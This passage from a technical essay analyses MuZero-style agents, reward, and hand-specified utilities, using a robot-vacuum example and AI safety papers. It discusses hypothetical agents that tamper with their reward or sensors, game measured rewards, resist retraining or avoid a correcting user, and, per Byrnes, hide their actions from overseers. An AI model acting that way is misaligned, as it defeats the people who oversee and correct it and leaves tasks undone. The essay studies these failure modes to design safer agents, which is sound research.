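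Byrnes also distinguishes weak wireheading, in which an agent favours a higher reward signal when other things are equal, from strong wireheading, in which nothing else matters to it. He expects the weak form at most, because many other features of the world also receive credit. He compares this to people, most of whom like to feel good but also care about other things.

The same reasoning suggests that a sufficiently capable agent might resist having its reward changed. If the robot's model could predict that a reprogrammed dock would turn it into a robot that cleans less, the robot would score that future low using its present estimates. Byrnes expects an agent that understands its own training process to interfere with that process by default, unless training has led it to value being corrected. The published versions of MuZero learn from boards and screens that contain nothing about their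 own training, so they lack the information to make such a plan.

### The objection from planning

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made the better-known version of the claim in 2022, arguing that reward is not the optimisation target of trained agents. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that deal with rubbish, which need not concern the button. *Reward is the optimization target*, a reply to Turner, restates the claim in a narrower form that is hard to dispute, namely that training with current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward function.

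Turner's argument concerned model-free methods, and commenters objected that it fits planning agents poorly. Their example was an agent that has learned to seek raspberries and could reach a more rewarding blueberry. Turner suggested that a sufficiently reflective agent would avoid the blueberry because it would foresee that the reward would retrain it to seek blueberries. One commenter replied that a model able to predict this retraining must already predict the high reward, so an efficient planning agent like EfficientZero would go and get the blueberry. Another pointed out that the agent's learned values also guide its choice and may conflict with the predicted reward.

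The objection seems right for MuZero, but incomplete. The search adds predicted rewards directly to a plan's score, and no term in that score represents a future change to the networks. If the model predicts a large reward for the blueberry, the search will favour it unless the values that follow are much lower. But the model has to make that prediction before the agent has eaten a blueberry, and MuZero has no reward targets for actions it has not taken.

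An exchange in *Why do you think that a model-based approach will outperform a model-free approach?* applies the objection to AlphaZero. One participant argues that AlphaZero clearly pursues the reward for winning, because it searches a simulator of Go until it reaches finished games, which a fixed rule scores as won or lost. Turner, quoted there, accepts that some planning algorithms optimise the reward. He has denied elsewhere that AlphaZero is one of them, because its search relies so heavily on learned values.

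The argument that the agent pursues reward is weaker for MuZero than for AlphaZero. With unlimited time, AlphaZero's search would find the best plan under the real rules, while MuZero's would find the best plan under its learned model. More search brings MuZero closer to the highest predicted reward, which matches the highest actual reward only if training has made the model's predictions accurate.

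### Would a capable agent take control of its reward?

Many researchers expect more advanced agents to try to control their own reward. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter write that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in how it receives its reward. They review the arguments that this would happen with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, which considers every computable explanation of its experience. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the claim to advanced agents in general in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022).

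For example, collecting dust and receiving a number from the dock have always occurred together for the robot vacuum. Its reward could therefore come from the dust or from the number, and its experience fits both explanations equally well. They predict different rewards only when the robot interferes with the dock. Suppose cleaning the kitchen brings 10 under either explanation, while faking the number would bring 100 if the second is right and nothing if the first is. Faking then has the higher expected reward once the second explanation has a probability above 10%. The robot might try it at a much lower probability, because a single attempt would show which explanation is right, and it could use that knowledge every later evening.

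The conclusion depends on several assumptions, and the arguments of Byrnes and Turner bear on some of them:

| Assumption | Reason to doubt it for a MuZero-style agent |
|---|---|
| The agent considers the explanation that the number itself is what counts | MuZero's loss doesn't require the model to represent the dock if the dock always behaves the same way |
| Nothing strongly favours the intended explanation | Under Finders Keepers, dust keeps the credit if the robot learned about it first |
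| The agent weighs the explanations and sees the benefit of testing them | MuZero makes a single prediction for each action and explores by random noise, without planning to learn |
| The agent can reach the source of its reward, and nobody can stop it | An Atari agent has only joystick moves, while a robot may be able to reach its dock |

These doubts concern MuZero as published, and a more capable planner might satisfy all four assumptions. Random exploration could also be enough, without any reasoning about explanations. If the robot bumps into the dock and the dock sends a score of 100, the replay buffer gains a reward target of 100 for that action. Training raises the predicted reward, and the agent will plan to repeat the action in later searches. Byrnes still thinks it is a bad idea to control a robot with a reward button that the robot could take.

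Cohen and colleagues propose removing the incentive instead of relying on the agent to overlook it. They describe an agent that learns from a human mentor, collects at least as much reward as the mentor, and asks for help less and less often. Under a formal assumption that they test empirically, the agent's model eventually includes the fact that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward, so it has no reason to seek power there.

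### Rewards from measured signals and user feedback

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes an agent whose reward function would change throughout its life. Silver and Sutton expect the next generation of AI systems to become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience rather than human data. The rewards would come from what they call grounded signals, which are measurable quantities in the world such as costs, exam results or energy use.

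A single fixed signal would not let users direct such a system toward their own goals. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest making the reward function a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and combines the measured signals according to the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for someone learning Spanish. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust the reward network. The system would thus optimize user feedback at the upper level and the measured signals at the lower level, so a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning.

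Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI may come from agents that resemble MuZero more than language models, but he thinks the plan for directing them would fail. Part of his objection is that an agent can improve the measurements without achieving the goal. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can earn more by strapping it to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects such failures to become a serious problem again, because programmers write these reward functions in code instead of natural language.

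Byrnes's other objection applies even to a perfect reward function. The agent judges a plan by its learned values before carrying it out, and the reward function can correct those values only afterwards. That is soon enough for most mistakes, but too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug. Taking it would be rewarding, but they judge the plan bad by their learned values, so they never try it. Some people with an addiction take medication that stops the drug from being rewarding, which amounts to changing their own reward function to suit their values.

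User feedback answers part of this criticism. A user who finds the tracker on the paint shaker can report it, and the reward network can then learn to ignore those steps. Developers already do something similar when they watch an agent, switch it off and edit the reward. Byrnes accepts that this will keep working for some time, but he expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing. A commenter on Byrnes's essay is more hopeful, suggesting that developers may have to solve much of the reward-gaming problem anyway, because agents that game their rewards may never become extremely capable.

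The paint shaker example requires only a reward function that counts steps and a planner that finds an easier way to produce them, so it doesn't depend on an advanced agent. Byrnes's prediction that agents will deceive their users is more speculative. He supports it with arguments and comparisons with people, not with experiments on the kind of agent Silver and Sutton propose.

The experiments on local changes suggest a more ordinary problem with the proposal. Each time the user sets a new goal or gives feedback, the reward function changes, and the agent's predicted rewards, values and policy prior all become somewhat outdated. Relabelling would help, because the agent could store the measured signals and recompute the reward whenever the reward network changed, but the values and the prior would still need retraining. Byrnes suggests a different design, in which the agent learns to predict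 several quantities and a simple formula combines them into a score. A supervisor could then immediately change what the agent pursues by changing the formula.

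## Choosing which prediction a utility should read

Specifying a utility gives a designer direct control over what an agent plans for, but the designer must choose which prediction the utility takes as input. A MuZero-style model can supply three: predicted reward, predicted observations (if the designer has added a decoder), and an estimate of the state of the world, which a readout extracts from the latent state. All three may rank plans the same way as long as the agent does not tamper with its sensors or its reward function.

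### Three inputs and three plans

Suppose the robot vacuum's dock now calculates the reward from the robot's camera, as the share of the floor that looks clean. The floor is 40% clean, and an evening of cleaning would bring it to 90%. The robot could instead cover its camera with a photograph of a spotless floor, or change the dock's program so that it sends a reward of 5 regardless of what the camera shows. The robot's model correctly predicts the results of all three plans.

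| Plan | Predicted reward | Clean share of the predicted image | Clean share of the floor, by the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cover the camera with the photograph | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Change the dock's program | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A utility that reads predicted reward favours changing the program, one that reads the predicted image favours the photograph, and only one that reads the estimated state favours cleaning. The model's predictions are already correct in this example, so more training wouldn't help. A less accurate model might even be safer, since it could fail to predict what the photograph would do.

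### The delusion box

The photograph is a simple case of a *delusion box*, an idea from 2011. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device between the environment and the agent:

$$o_t = d(a_t,\, o^e_t)$$

Here *o^e* is the observation the environment sends, *o* is the one the agent receives, and *d* is a program the agent writes as part of its action. The agent can therefore give itself any observation it chooses.

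Ring and Orseau asked which agents would use the box. They considered idealised agents patterned on AIXI, starting with a reinforcement learner whose reward, between 0 and 1, arrives as part of the observation. Let *P* be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because the agent can give itself a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

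$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.5, that is a probability of two-thirds, which the agent could reach by exploring.

An agent that wants its observations to satisfy some goal as soon as possible may need far less evidence. Ring and Orseau halve the goal's value with every step of delay. If faking the right observations takes 1 step and achieving the goal takes 11, the agent will use the box once *P* exceeds 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An agent that earns points for predicting its observations also uses the box, to make them easy to predict. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, because it learns little from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't prove them rigorously.

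The reinforcement learner has to replace only its reward and can still see everything else, while the goal seeker has to replace its observations, which leaves it blind. The need to see can protect the robot vacuum from tampering to some extent, since a robot with a photograph over its only camera will drive into the furniture. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this protection disappears if the agent and the reward function use separate sensors. If the robot steers by one camera and the dock scores the floor through another, the robot can cover the dock's camera and still see where it is going.

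A designer who has to use observations could let the formula read the robot's actions as well, and award no points once the robot has covered a camera. Everitt and colleagues show that a formula of this kind can always prevent the problem if some fixed sequence of decisions reliably does the task, because the formula could award points only for those decisions. But a designer who could write down that sequence would not need a planner. A more practical formula would have to anticipate every way the robot could interfere with the camera.

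### A utility on the inferred state

People often care about things they can't see. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) gives the example of his dogs, which he couldn't see but believed were resting in the kitchen. He judged their happiness from his mental model of the house. Watching a film would change what he saw, but not how happy he thought the dogs were.

Hibbard proposes giving artificial agents the same kind of motive, in two steps. The agent first learns a model *q* from its history *h* of actions and observations. It then calculates its utility from the hidden states *z* that the model infers:

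$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

The sum is an average over the possible hidden states. If the model gives a 70% chance that the floor is 40% clean and a 30% chance that somebody has since cleaned it to 90%, the utility is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55.

The model's input history has to include actions as well as images. From images alone, the model could wrongly predict a clean floor when the camera shows the photograph. If the history also included the action of covering the camera, the model could predict that the camera would show a clean floor while the real floor remained dirty.

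Hibbard tested the idea on two small examples. In one, the environment has three on–off variables that run through a repeating cycle of seven combinations, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can overwrite both observations, but it would then miss the disturbances and guess less accurately, so it leaves them alone. In the other, the agent predicts a variable that the environment redraws at random every four steps. An agent that watches the variable scores 0.875 on average, while one that overwrites its observation scores 0.5.

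Both utilities reward correct guesses, which gives the agent a reason to keep its view clear. The cleaning robot's utility rewards a clean floor, so the robot needs its camera only while it is looking for dirt. After that, it has no reason to keep the camera uncovered, but it has no reason to cover it either, because the photograph doesn't raise its score. Hibbard notes a similar exception for fully predictable environments, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to look. He also acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for agents in general.

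The proposal requires a lot of the model, starting with the variable being in it. Hibbard's agent picks the model that best explains all its observations, favoring shorter ones. Two on–off variables have only four combinations and can't produce a cycle of seven, so any good explanation must include a third. A model trained with MuZero's loss might leave that variable out, so Hibbard's proposal suits a model with extra training signals much better than it suits MuZero as published.

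The agent also has to find the variable. Hibbard's agent searches its learned model for a variable that matches the description "the environment variable that is not observed". This works because exactly one variable fits. If none or several did, the agent would fail or have to keep learning. For agents in the physical world, Hibbard suggests descriptions in text, images and sounds, and assumes that an algorithm can match them to the model. He expects designers to know enough about the world to write such descriptions, but accepts that the method is impossible if they know nothing about the environment.

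The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the same idea, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. It argues that an agent with such a poor model would have much simpler problems than wireheading.

Finally, some later observation must be able to reveal the truth. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world in which an agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, but can also clear them off. Because the clear view may return, a model can predict observations better if it keeps track of the real diamonds. If the robot vacuum glued the photograph on permanently, its later images would not depend on the floor, so tracking the dirt would no longer improve the model's predictions.

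Poor labels could remove this benefit. If people train the readout by labelling recorded images, and some of the images show the photograph, they would label the floor in those images as clean. The readout would then learn to predict what the camera shows, and the utility would in effect be a utility on observations. Labels from a separate source, such as a person who inspects the kitchen, would correct this if some of the inspections took place while the camera was covered.

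### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Changing the dock's program pays only if the new program gets to score the result. Everitt and colleagues study agents that remove this advantage by scoring every predicted future with the reward function that is in force now. They credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used it in a 2007 design for programs that can rewrite themselves. If Θ stands for the reward function's settings and *k* for the present moment, the change is

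$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

The sum on the left scores each future state *S* with the function that will apply at that time, while the sum on the right always uses today's function. With the sum on the right, the plan to change the dock's program scores 0.4 instead of 5, because the old program would still give a dirty floor 0.4.

MuZero doesn't follow this rule, because its search uses learned estimates of reward. To follow it, the planner would need a copy of the reward function to use as a specified utility, and a prediction of that function's inputs.

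The rule leaves open how the agent should plan for its own later behaviour. In another of the grid worlds, the reward function mistakenly pays for rocks and penalises diamonds. A user corrects it if the agent walks past, and two special tiles let the agent flip either setting itself. The best plan depends on the type of agent:

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
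| It scores with today's function and predicts how a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks |
| It scores with today's function and plans as if it would always follow that function | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and collects diamonds once corrected |
| It tries to learn the function that the user intended | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

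The rock collector avoids the user because its current, mistaken function gives a low score to a future in which it switches to diamonds. The agent that plans as if its function would never change has no reason to avoid the user, because the correction doesn't affect the score of any plan. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between these two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

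*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls agents "ignorant" if they judge the future by their current utility and don't foresee changes to themselves. According to the paper, agents are typically ignorant in this sense when their designers assumed that actions can't affect the agent itself. A MuZero-style planner with a specified utility for board games or Atari would probably be one of these agents.

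The agent that learns the user's intention can plan ahead for corrections, but it depends on its designers' assumptions about how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants. It may also seek that feedback too eagerly. Everitt and colleagues mention that such an agent might forcefully interrogate its user.

Today's reward function can still receive false input. If the dock's current program scores images, the photograph scores 1.0 under both the old rule and the new one. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They suggest combining the two ideas by having today's function score the state the agent's model infers. Under their assumptions, the agent then gains nothing by changing the function or feeding it false images.

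One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might gain by changing it to persuade them to cooperate. The function also has to interpret the inferred state correctly, or the agent may look for states that the function misinterprets. The combination doesn't correct a reward function that was wrong from the start, as in the case of the rocks. The evidence consists of formal arguments and small worked examples. Everitt and colleagues leave building practical versions and testing them where tampering is possible to later work.

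### Carrying a utility over to a relearned model

A utility defined on a variable in a learned model depends on that variable keeping its meaning. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A formula that rewards a high first number would encourage opposite behaviour in the two models, even though the world is the same. Further training can change a model's representation in this way, and MuZero's networks keep changing as long as training continues.

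An agent that plans for its own later behaviour may then have a reason to resist further training, because a new model would make it pursue a different goal, as judged by its present model. As with the reward function, the agent doesn't have this reason if it plans as if its present model will stay in use.

Sometimes the new model contains different things, rather than just representing the same things differently. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its utility defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, the formula has no input. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also describes this problem, in which we find that objects we value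 are missing from better models of the world.

A possible solution is to map each state *s* of the new model to a state φ(*s*) of the old one, and give *s* the score that the old utility *U* assigns to that old state. The new utility is then *U*(φ(*s*)). To find φ, de Blanc searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

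In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five squares. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map from ten runs of the search gives these results, to which the last row adds a different goal:

| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
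| Matching square in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was the old third square | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The translation works well for the right-hand end, which the agent can recognise in both models. The other goal has no exact counterpart. The map matches squares by how they behave and contains no information about why the designer cared about the third square.

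de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is too slow for large models. It also requires a finite list of states, which MuZero's latent vectors don't provide. For a retrained MuZero, fitting a new readout to the same labelled situations would be simpler, because the labels fix the variable's meaning outside the model. But if the new model reveals situations that the old labels didn't cover, someone still has to decide how to label them.

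### The pointers problem

Even a fixed model may lack what people care about. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend on hidden variables in people's models of the world. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of others, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. They care about how these things really are, not about their own estimates, so a person who wants a missing friend to be happy wants this to be true, not just to believe it.

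An AI that learns from people's judgements may learn their estimates of how good a world is, rather than what they want. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of the worlds contain a genocide, but most of the pictures don't show it. The person marks down only the worlds where it appears in the news, and the AI concludes that people want genocides to stay out of the news. The labelled photographs of the kitchen floor have the same fault.

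Reading the true state instead of the estimate seems to solve this only if what the person values exists. Wentworth asks what the AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, the true state contains nothing for the utility to read. An AI that adopts the person's model will make false predictions, but a better model has no variable for the happiness of ghosts.

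The same difficulty arises when a person is confused about something real. Suppose the robot vacuum's owner believes, as many doctors once did, that disease comes from bad air, and asks the robot to remove the bad air. An accurate model of the house contains smells, humidity and bacteria, but no bad air in the owner's sense. The robot could remove the smells, which the owner notices, or the bacteria, which can cause the disease the owner fears. More accurate predictions can't settle which of these the request refers to.

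Wentworth thinks some variables have real counterparts. "Tree" describes a pattern that occurs all over the world, and even an alien could discover that studying one tree helps to predict others. The share of a floor that is clean is similar, since people can measure it and would mostly agree on the result. The pointers problem is therefore a weak objection to a utility for a narrow, measurable task. It is a much stronger objection to having an agent optimise human welfare, because people disagree about what that variable is and can't check most of its values.

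### Treating a learned value as the goal

Because naming a state variable is so difficult, a utility could instead read the value output, which MuZero already computes for every latent state. The drawback is that this output can be high even for situations that are good only because of what they lead to.

In the first robot vacuum example, the hallway had a value of 8 because the robot could drive from there to the kitchen, which had a value of 10. The battery lasts for one job, so the value after cleaning is 0. Suppose a designer uses the learned value as the utility and sums it over every step, with a discount of 0.9. Driving to the kitchen and cleaning it scores 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17. Waiting in the hallway forever scores 8 + 7.2 + 6.48 + … = 80, so the robot never cleans anything. Scoring only the last state of each plan doesn't help, because a plan that ends in the hallway scores 8 and one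 that ends with a clean kitchen scores 0.

MuZero's own search avoids this by adding the value only once, at the end of an imagined sequence. Waiting one step is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, less than the 8 for setting off at once.

A small mistake of this kind can be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0 and occasionally reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can stay or move on to a goal state with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state.

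Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer's formula wrongly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's, instead of −1. By that formula, a full round earns 105, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

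Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward has this effect in their three-state environment if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The theorem doesn't cover other environments, but they identify two warning signs for those: the agent can't often return to states with high reward, and it can easily remain in states with high value but low reward. The vacuum cleaner shows both signs, since it can clean only once per charge but can wait in the hallway indefinitely.

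A reward function learned from human choices can have the same fault. People often prefer an option because of what it will lead to, while a common learning method assumes that they judge only the rewards they have seen. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps in this way, the method can learn the value function itself, apart from a constant. They cite an earlier experiment in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Its reward function apparently rewarded being close to the key. A utility that reads predicted reward would have the same error.

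A designer who wants to build on learned values could instead use the *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the value of the state. In the hallway, waiting has an advantage of 7.2 − 8 = −0.8 and driving to the kitchen has an advantage of 0, so the agent no longer gains by waiting. An exact advantage function leaves the best policy unchanged, but Marklund and colleagues report that agents in earlier experiments did poorly when the learned reward only approximated it. The advantage is also still based on the old reward, so it can't give the agent a new goal.

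Designers can make the same mistake when they write a formula by hand. In a boat-racing game, the designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle through the same targets without finishing a lap. Similarly, if the owner of a robot vacuum added points for entering the kitchen, the robot might drive in and out all evening. The original formula scores only the share of the floor that will be clean at six. It gives no points for entering the kitchen, but the search can still find that the robot has to go there to clean more of the floor.

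## Attaching a specified utility to the model's predictions

A designer who has chosen a utility that reads the estimated state still has to connect it to a trained agent. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI alignment, suggested a way to do this in the comments on his essay *Love in a Simbox Is All You Need*. His example is an agent that makes as many diamond tools as it can in the video game Minecraft:

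1. Train the world model of a MuZero-like agent until it matches the real game.
2. Find where the model represents diamond tools.
3. Write a function that counts them.
4. Put this function in place of the game's score, and train the full agent.

Cannell was replying to a commenter who didn't know how to build an agent with a clear "utility function module". Cannell's agent has a learned world model, a planner, and a hand-written utility function. The planner can also learn which states and actions are good, which saves computation, but he considers this optional.

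### Will the model match the game?

A model can minimize MuZero's loss without matching the game. In the mine where diamonds score nothing, a model that merges all the rooms already has the lowest possible loss, so training it "hard/long enough", as Cannell puts it, would not make it represent diamonds. In Minecraft, the result would depend on the score the agent first trains on. If the score counts wood, the model doesn't have to distinguish a diamond pickaxe from an iron one, since a pickaxe isn't the tool for cutting trees. It does have to distinguish them if the score counts obsidian, which a player can collect with a diamond pickaxe but not with an iron one.

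The world model therefore needs a broader training signal, such as reconstruction. Hafner and colleagues tested how much reconstruction contributes to DreamerV3 by stopping either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping its latent states. They found that DreamerV3 relies mostly on reconstruction.

Cannell also argues that a model that matches the game is functionally equivalent to Minecraft's code, and so contains a perfect representation of diamond tools. This does not follow, because functional equivalence only means that the model gives the same outputs as the game for the same inputs, and two programs can do this while storing information differently. Minecraft keeps a list of the player's items. A learned model could instead keep a record of everything the player has picked up, crafted and dropped, and work out the list only when the player opens the inventory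 screen. The record would contain the information, but a designer would need a readout that could work out the list from it.

With a perfect model and a decoder, the designer could also get the count by using the model to simulate opening the inventory, then counting the tools in the decoded image. This would add steps to every simulated future and would work only if the decoded image showed the inventory correctly.

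Current models don't do this reliably. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent with a world model trained on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. A person playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. But Hafner and colleagues describe their model as "far from a full clone of the game". It remembers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. Both faults would affect a count of diamond tools, because players carry tools in the inventory for much longer than 9.6 seconds.

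### What the utility does in the mine

Suppose the designer of the mine agent decides that a diamond is worth 1, taking gravel costs 0.2, and coal is worth nothing. The agent has trained only on coal, and its model gives every room the same latent state. A readout can then do no better than report a 10% chance of a diamond everywhere, which makes the expected utility of taking the object

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-0.2) = -0.08$$

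Digging has a utility of 0, so the planner digs in every room.

| Model | Utility of taking the object | What the agent does | Average utility per room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms merged | −0.08 everywhere | Digs everywhere | 0 |
| Rooms kept apart | 1 for a diamond, −0.2 for gravel | Takes diamonds, digs elsewhere | 0.1 |

The agent never takes a diamond, even though the formula in the first row is correct, the readout is as good as it can be, and the planning is perfect. If the readout gives a probability *p* of a diamond, taking the object has a utility of *p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) = 1.2*p* − 0.2, which is positive only when *p* is above one in six.

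The readout doesn't have to be perfect once the model separates the rooms. If it recognises 90% of the diamonds and mistakes 5% of the gravel for diamonds, the agent earns 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.081 per room. Because the penalty for gravel is only 0.2, the agent would still break even if the readout mistook half the gravel for diamonds.

Freezing the merged model and training everything else on the new utility would not help, because the readout, values and policy would still get the same input in every room.

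Retraining the representation function can fix the problem. Suppose a program uses the stored images to record the true utility each time the agent took an object. The merged model's best prediction is −0.08, which has an average squared error of 0.13. A model that separates the rooms can reduce the error to zero, so training now favours separating them.

This works only if the training targets come from outside the model. If the designer computed them with the readout, every target for taking an object would be −0.08. The merged model would also predict −0.08, so there would be no error to correct, and the agent would seem to have learned the new utility perfectly.

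Labelling the object on the floor is also more efficient than labelling the utility of each action. Whatever the agent does, 1 room in 10 contains a diamond. If the agent takes the object in a random tenth of the rooms, only 1 step in 100 shows it taking a diamond, so object labels provide ten times as many positive examples as utility labels. The formula then gives the utility of taking the object.

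### Putting the function into the search

In MuZero's search, a specified utility *U* takes the place of the predicted rewards. The score of the action at step *k* becomes

$$\sum_{i=k}^{l} \gamma^{\,i-k}\, U(s^{i-1}, a^i, s^i) \;+\; \gamma^{\,l-k+1}\, w(s^l)$$

where *w* is a new value function that predicts future utility instead of future reward.

For diamond tools, let *c*(*s*) be the number of tools that the readout finds in a latent state. A convenient choice is the change in that number:

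$$U(s^{i-1}, a^i, s^i) = c(s^i) - c(s^{i-1})$$

With a discount of 1, the intermediate counts cancel, and a path's utilities add up to the final count minus the initial one. The agent therefore gains nothing by dropping a tool and picking it up again. If the function instead added 1 for every tool picked up, the agent could gain utility indefinitely by repeating this.

Even if the utility function counts tools correctly, the agent may not make the tools the designer had in mind. A diamond shovel takes one diamond and a diamond pickaxe takes three, so an agent that maximises the number of tools will mostly make shovels. If the function counts only the tools the agent still has, the agent also has a reason not to use them, because tools eventually break.

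As after a change of reward, the old values need replacing too. Suppose the mine forks into two tunnels. Every room on the left has coal and no diamonds, and every room on the right has a diamond and no coal. The old value function gives the left tunnel a value of 10 and the right tunnel 0, while under the new utility the correct values are 0 and 10. If the designer changes only the step-by-step scores, a search that looks *n* steps into each tunnel calculates

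- left: 0 + 0.9ⁿ × 10
- right: 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 0

With a six-step search, left scores 5.3 and right scores 4.7, so the agent goes for the coal. It chooses the diamonds only if it searches at least seven steps ahead.

Minecraft requires much longer plans. Hafner and colleagues report that experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, a tool 24,000 steps away has a weight below 10⁻³⁰. In practice, the function would have no effect on the agent's first moves, and nearly every search would return a count of zero on every path. A designer would need to add intermediate goals, group many small actions into larger ones, or use a discount much closer to 1.

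### A procedure for a real attempt

1. Define the variable so that someone can check it without using the agent, for example as the number of diamond tools in the inventory according to the game's memory. Run the formula on recorded games and watch the ones that score highest.
2. Train the world model with MuZero's loss, a direct consistency loss and a head that predicts the count. Add reconstruction if the utility may later include other things.
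3. Collect labels for moments when the count changes and for similar moments when it doesn't. These should include tools that break, tools that the player drops or stores in a chest, and iron tools.
4. Fit the readout to both encoded and unrolled latent states, and have it give a probability for each possible count. This matters when the utility isn't proportional to the count. If the goal is to own at least two tools, an even chance of having none or four succeeds half the time, but the average count of two would look like certain success.
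5. Test the readout on unrolled states, to at least the depth that the search reaches. Include imagined actions with a known result. Trying to craft a shovel without any diamonds, for instance, should leave the count unchanged.
6. Put the utility into the search and retrain the values and policy. Relabel the stored games with the new utility, using labels instead of the readout wherever possible, and reanalyse them.
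7. Check the readout again after every update to the world model, using the same labelled situations each time, and refit it if its accuracy has dropped.
8. Let the agent play, and compare the number of tools it predicted with the number in the game's memory.

Rechecking the readout takes the most ongoing work. Cannell accepts that a designer would have to "continuously relocate" the variable. With MuZero's original training schedule, that would mean checking 1,000 versions of the networks. A readout trained as part of the network would change along with it, but would still need testing. It's simpler to train the world model first, freeze it while the values and policy learn, and refit the readout only after the next round of world-model training. As the mine example shows, this works only if the model makes the necessary distinctions before the freeze.

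For diamond tools, a designer could also write an ordinary reward function that reads the game's memory, and train MuZero on it. The reward output would learn from much the same labels as the readout, so the two approaches might perform similarly. The separate readout is more useful when the formula changes. If the designer of the mine agent lowered the penalty for taking gravel from 0.2 to 0.05, the planner could use the new number immediately, while a reward output would have to learn it from relabelled games. The values and policy would need retraining either way.

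### Dreamer 4's partial version of the recipe

Dreamer 4 trains a general world model of Minecraft before learning to pursue particular goals in it. It never plays the game during training, and learns only from recordings. The training has three phases:

- **World model.** One network learns to compress screen images by redrawing them with parts hidden. A second network, a transformer, learns to predict the next compressed image from earlier images and actions. There is no reward in this phase.
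- **Policy and reward.** The transformer receives a task as an extra input and learns to predict the recorded player's actions and the reward for that task. The rewards come from event records in the dataset, which show, for example, when a player mined a diamond.
- **Practice in imagination.** The transformer is now fixed. The policy and a value function train on imagined play, which the reward output scores.

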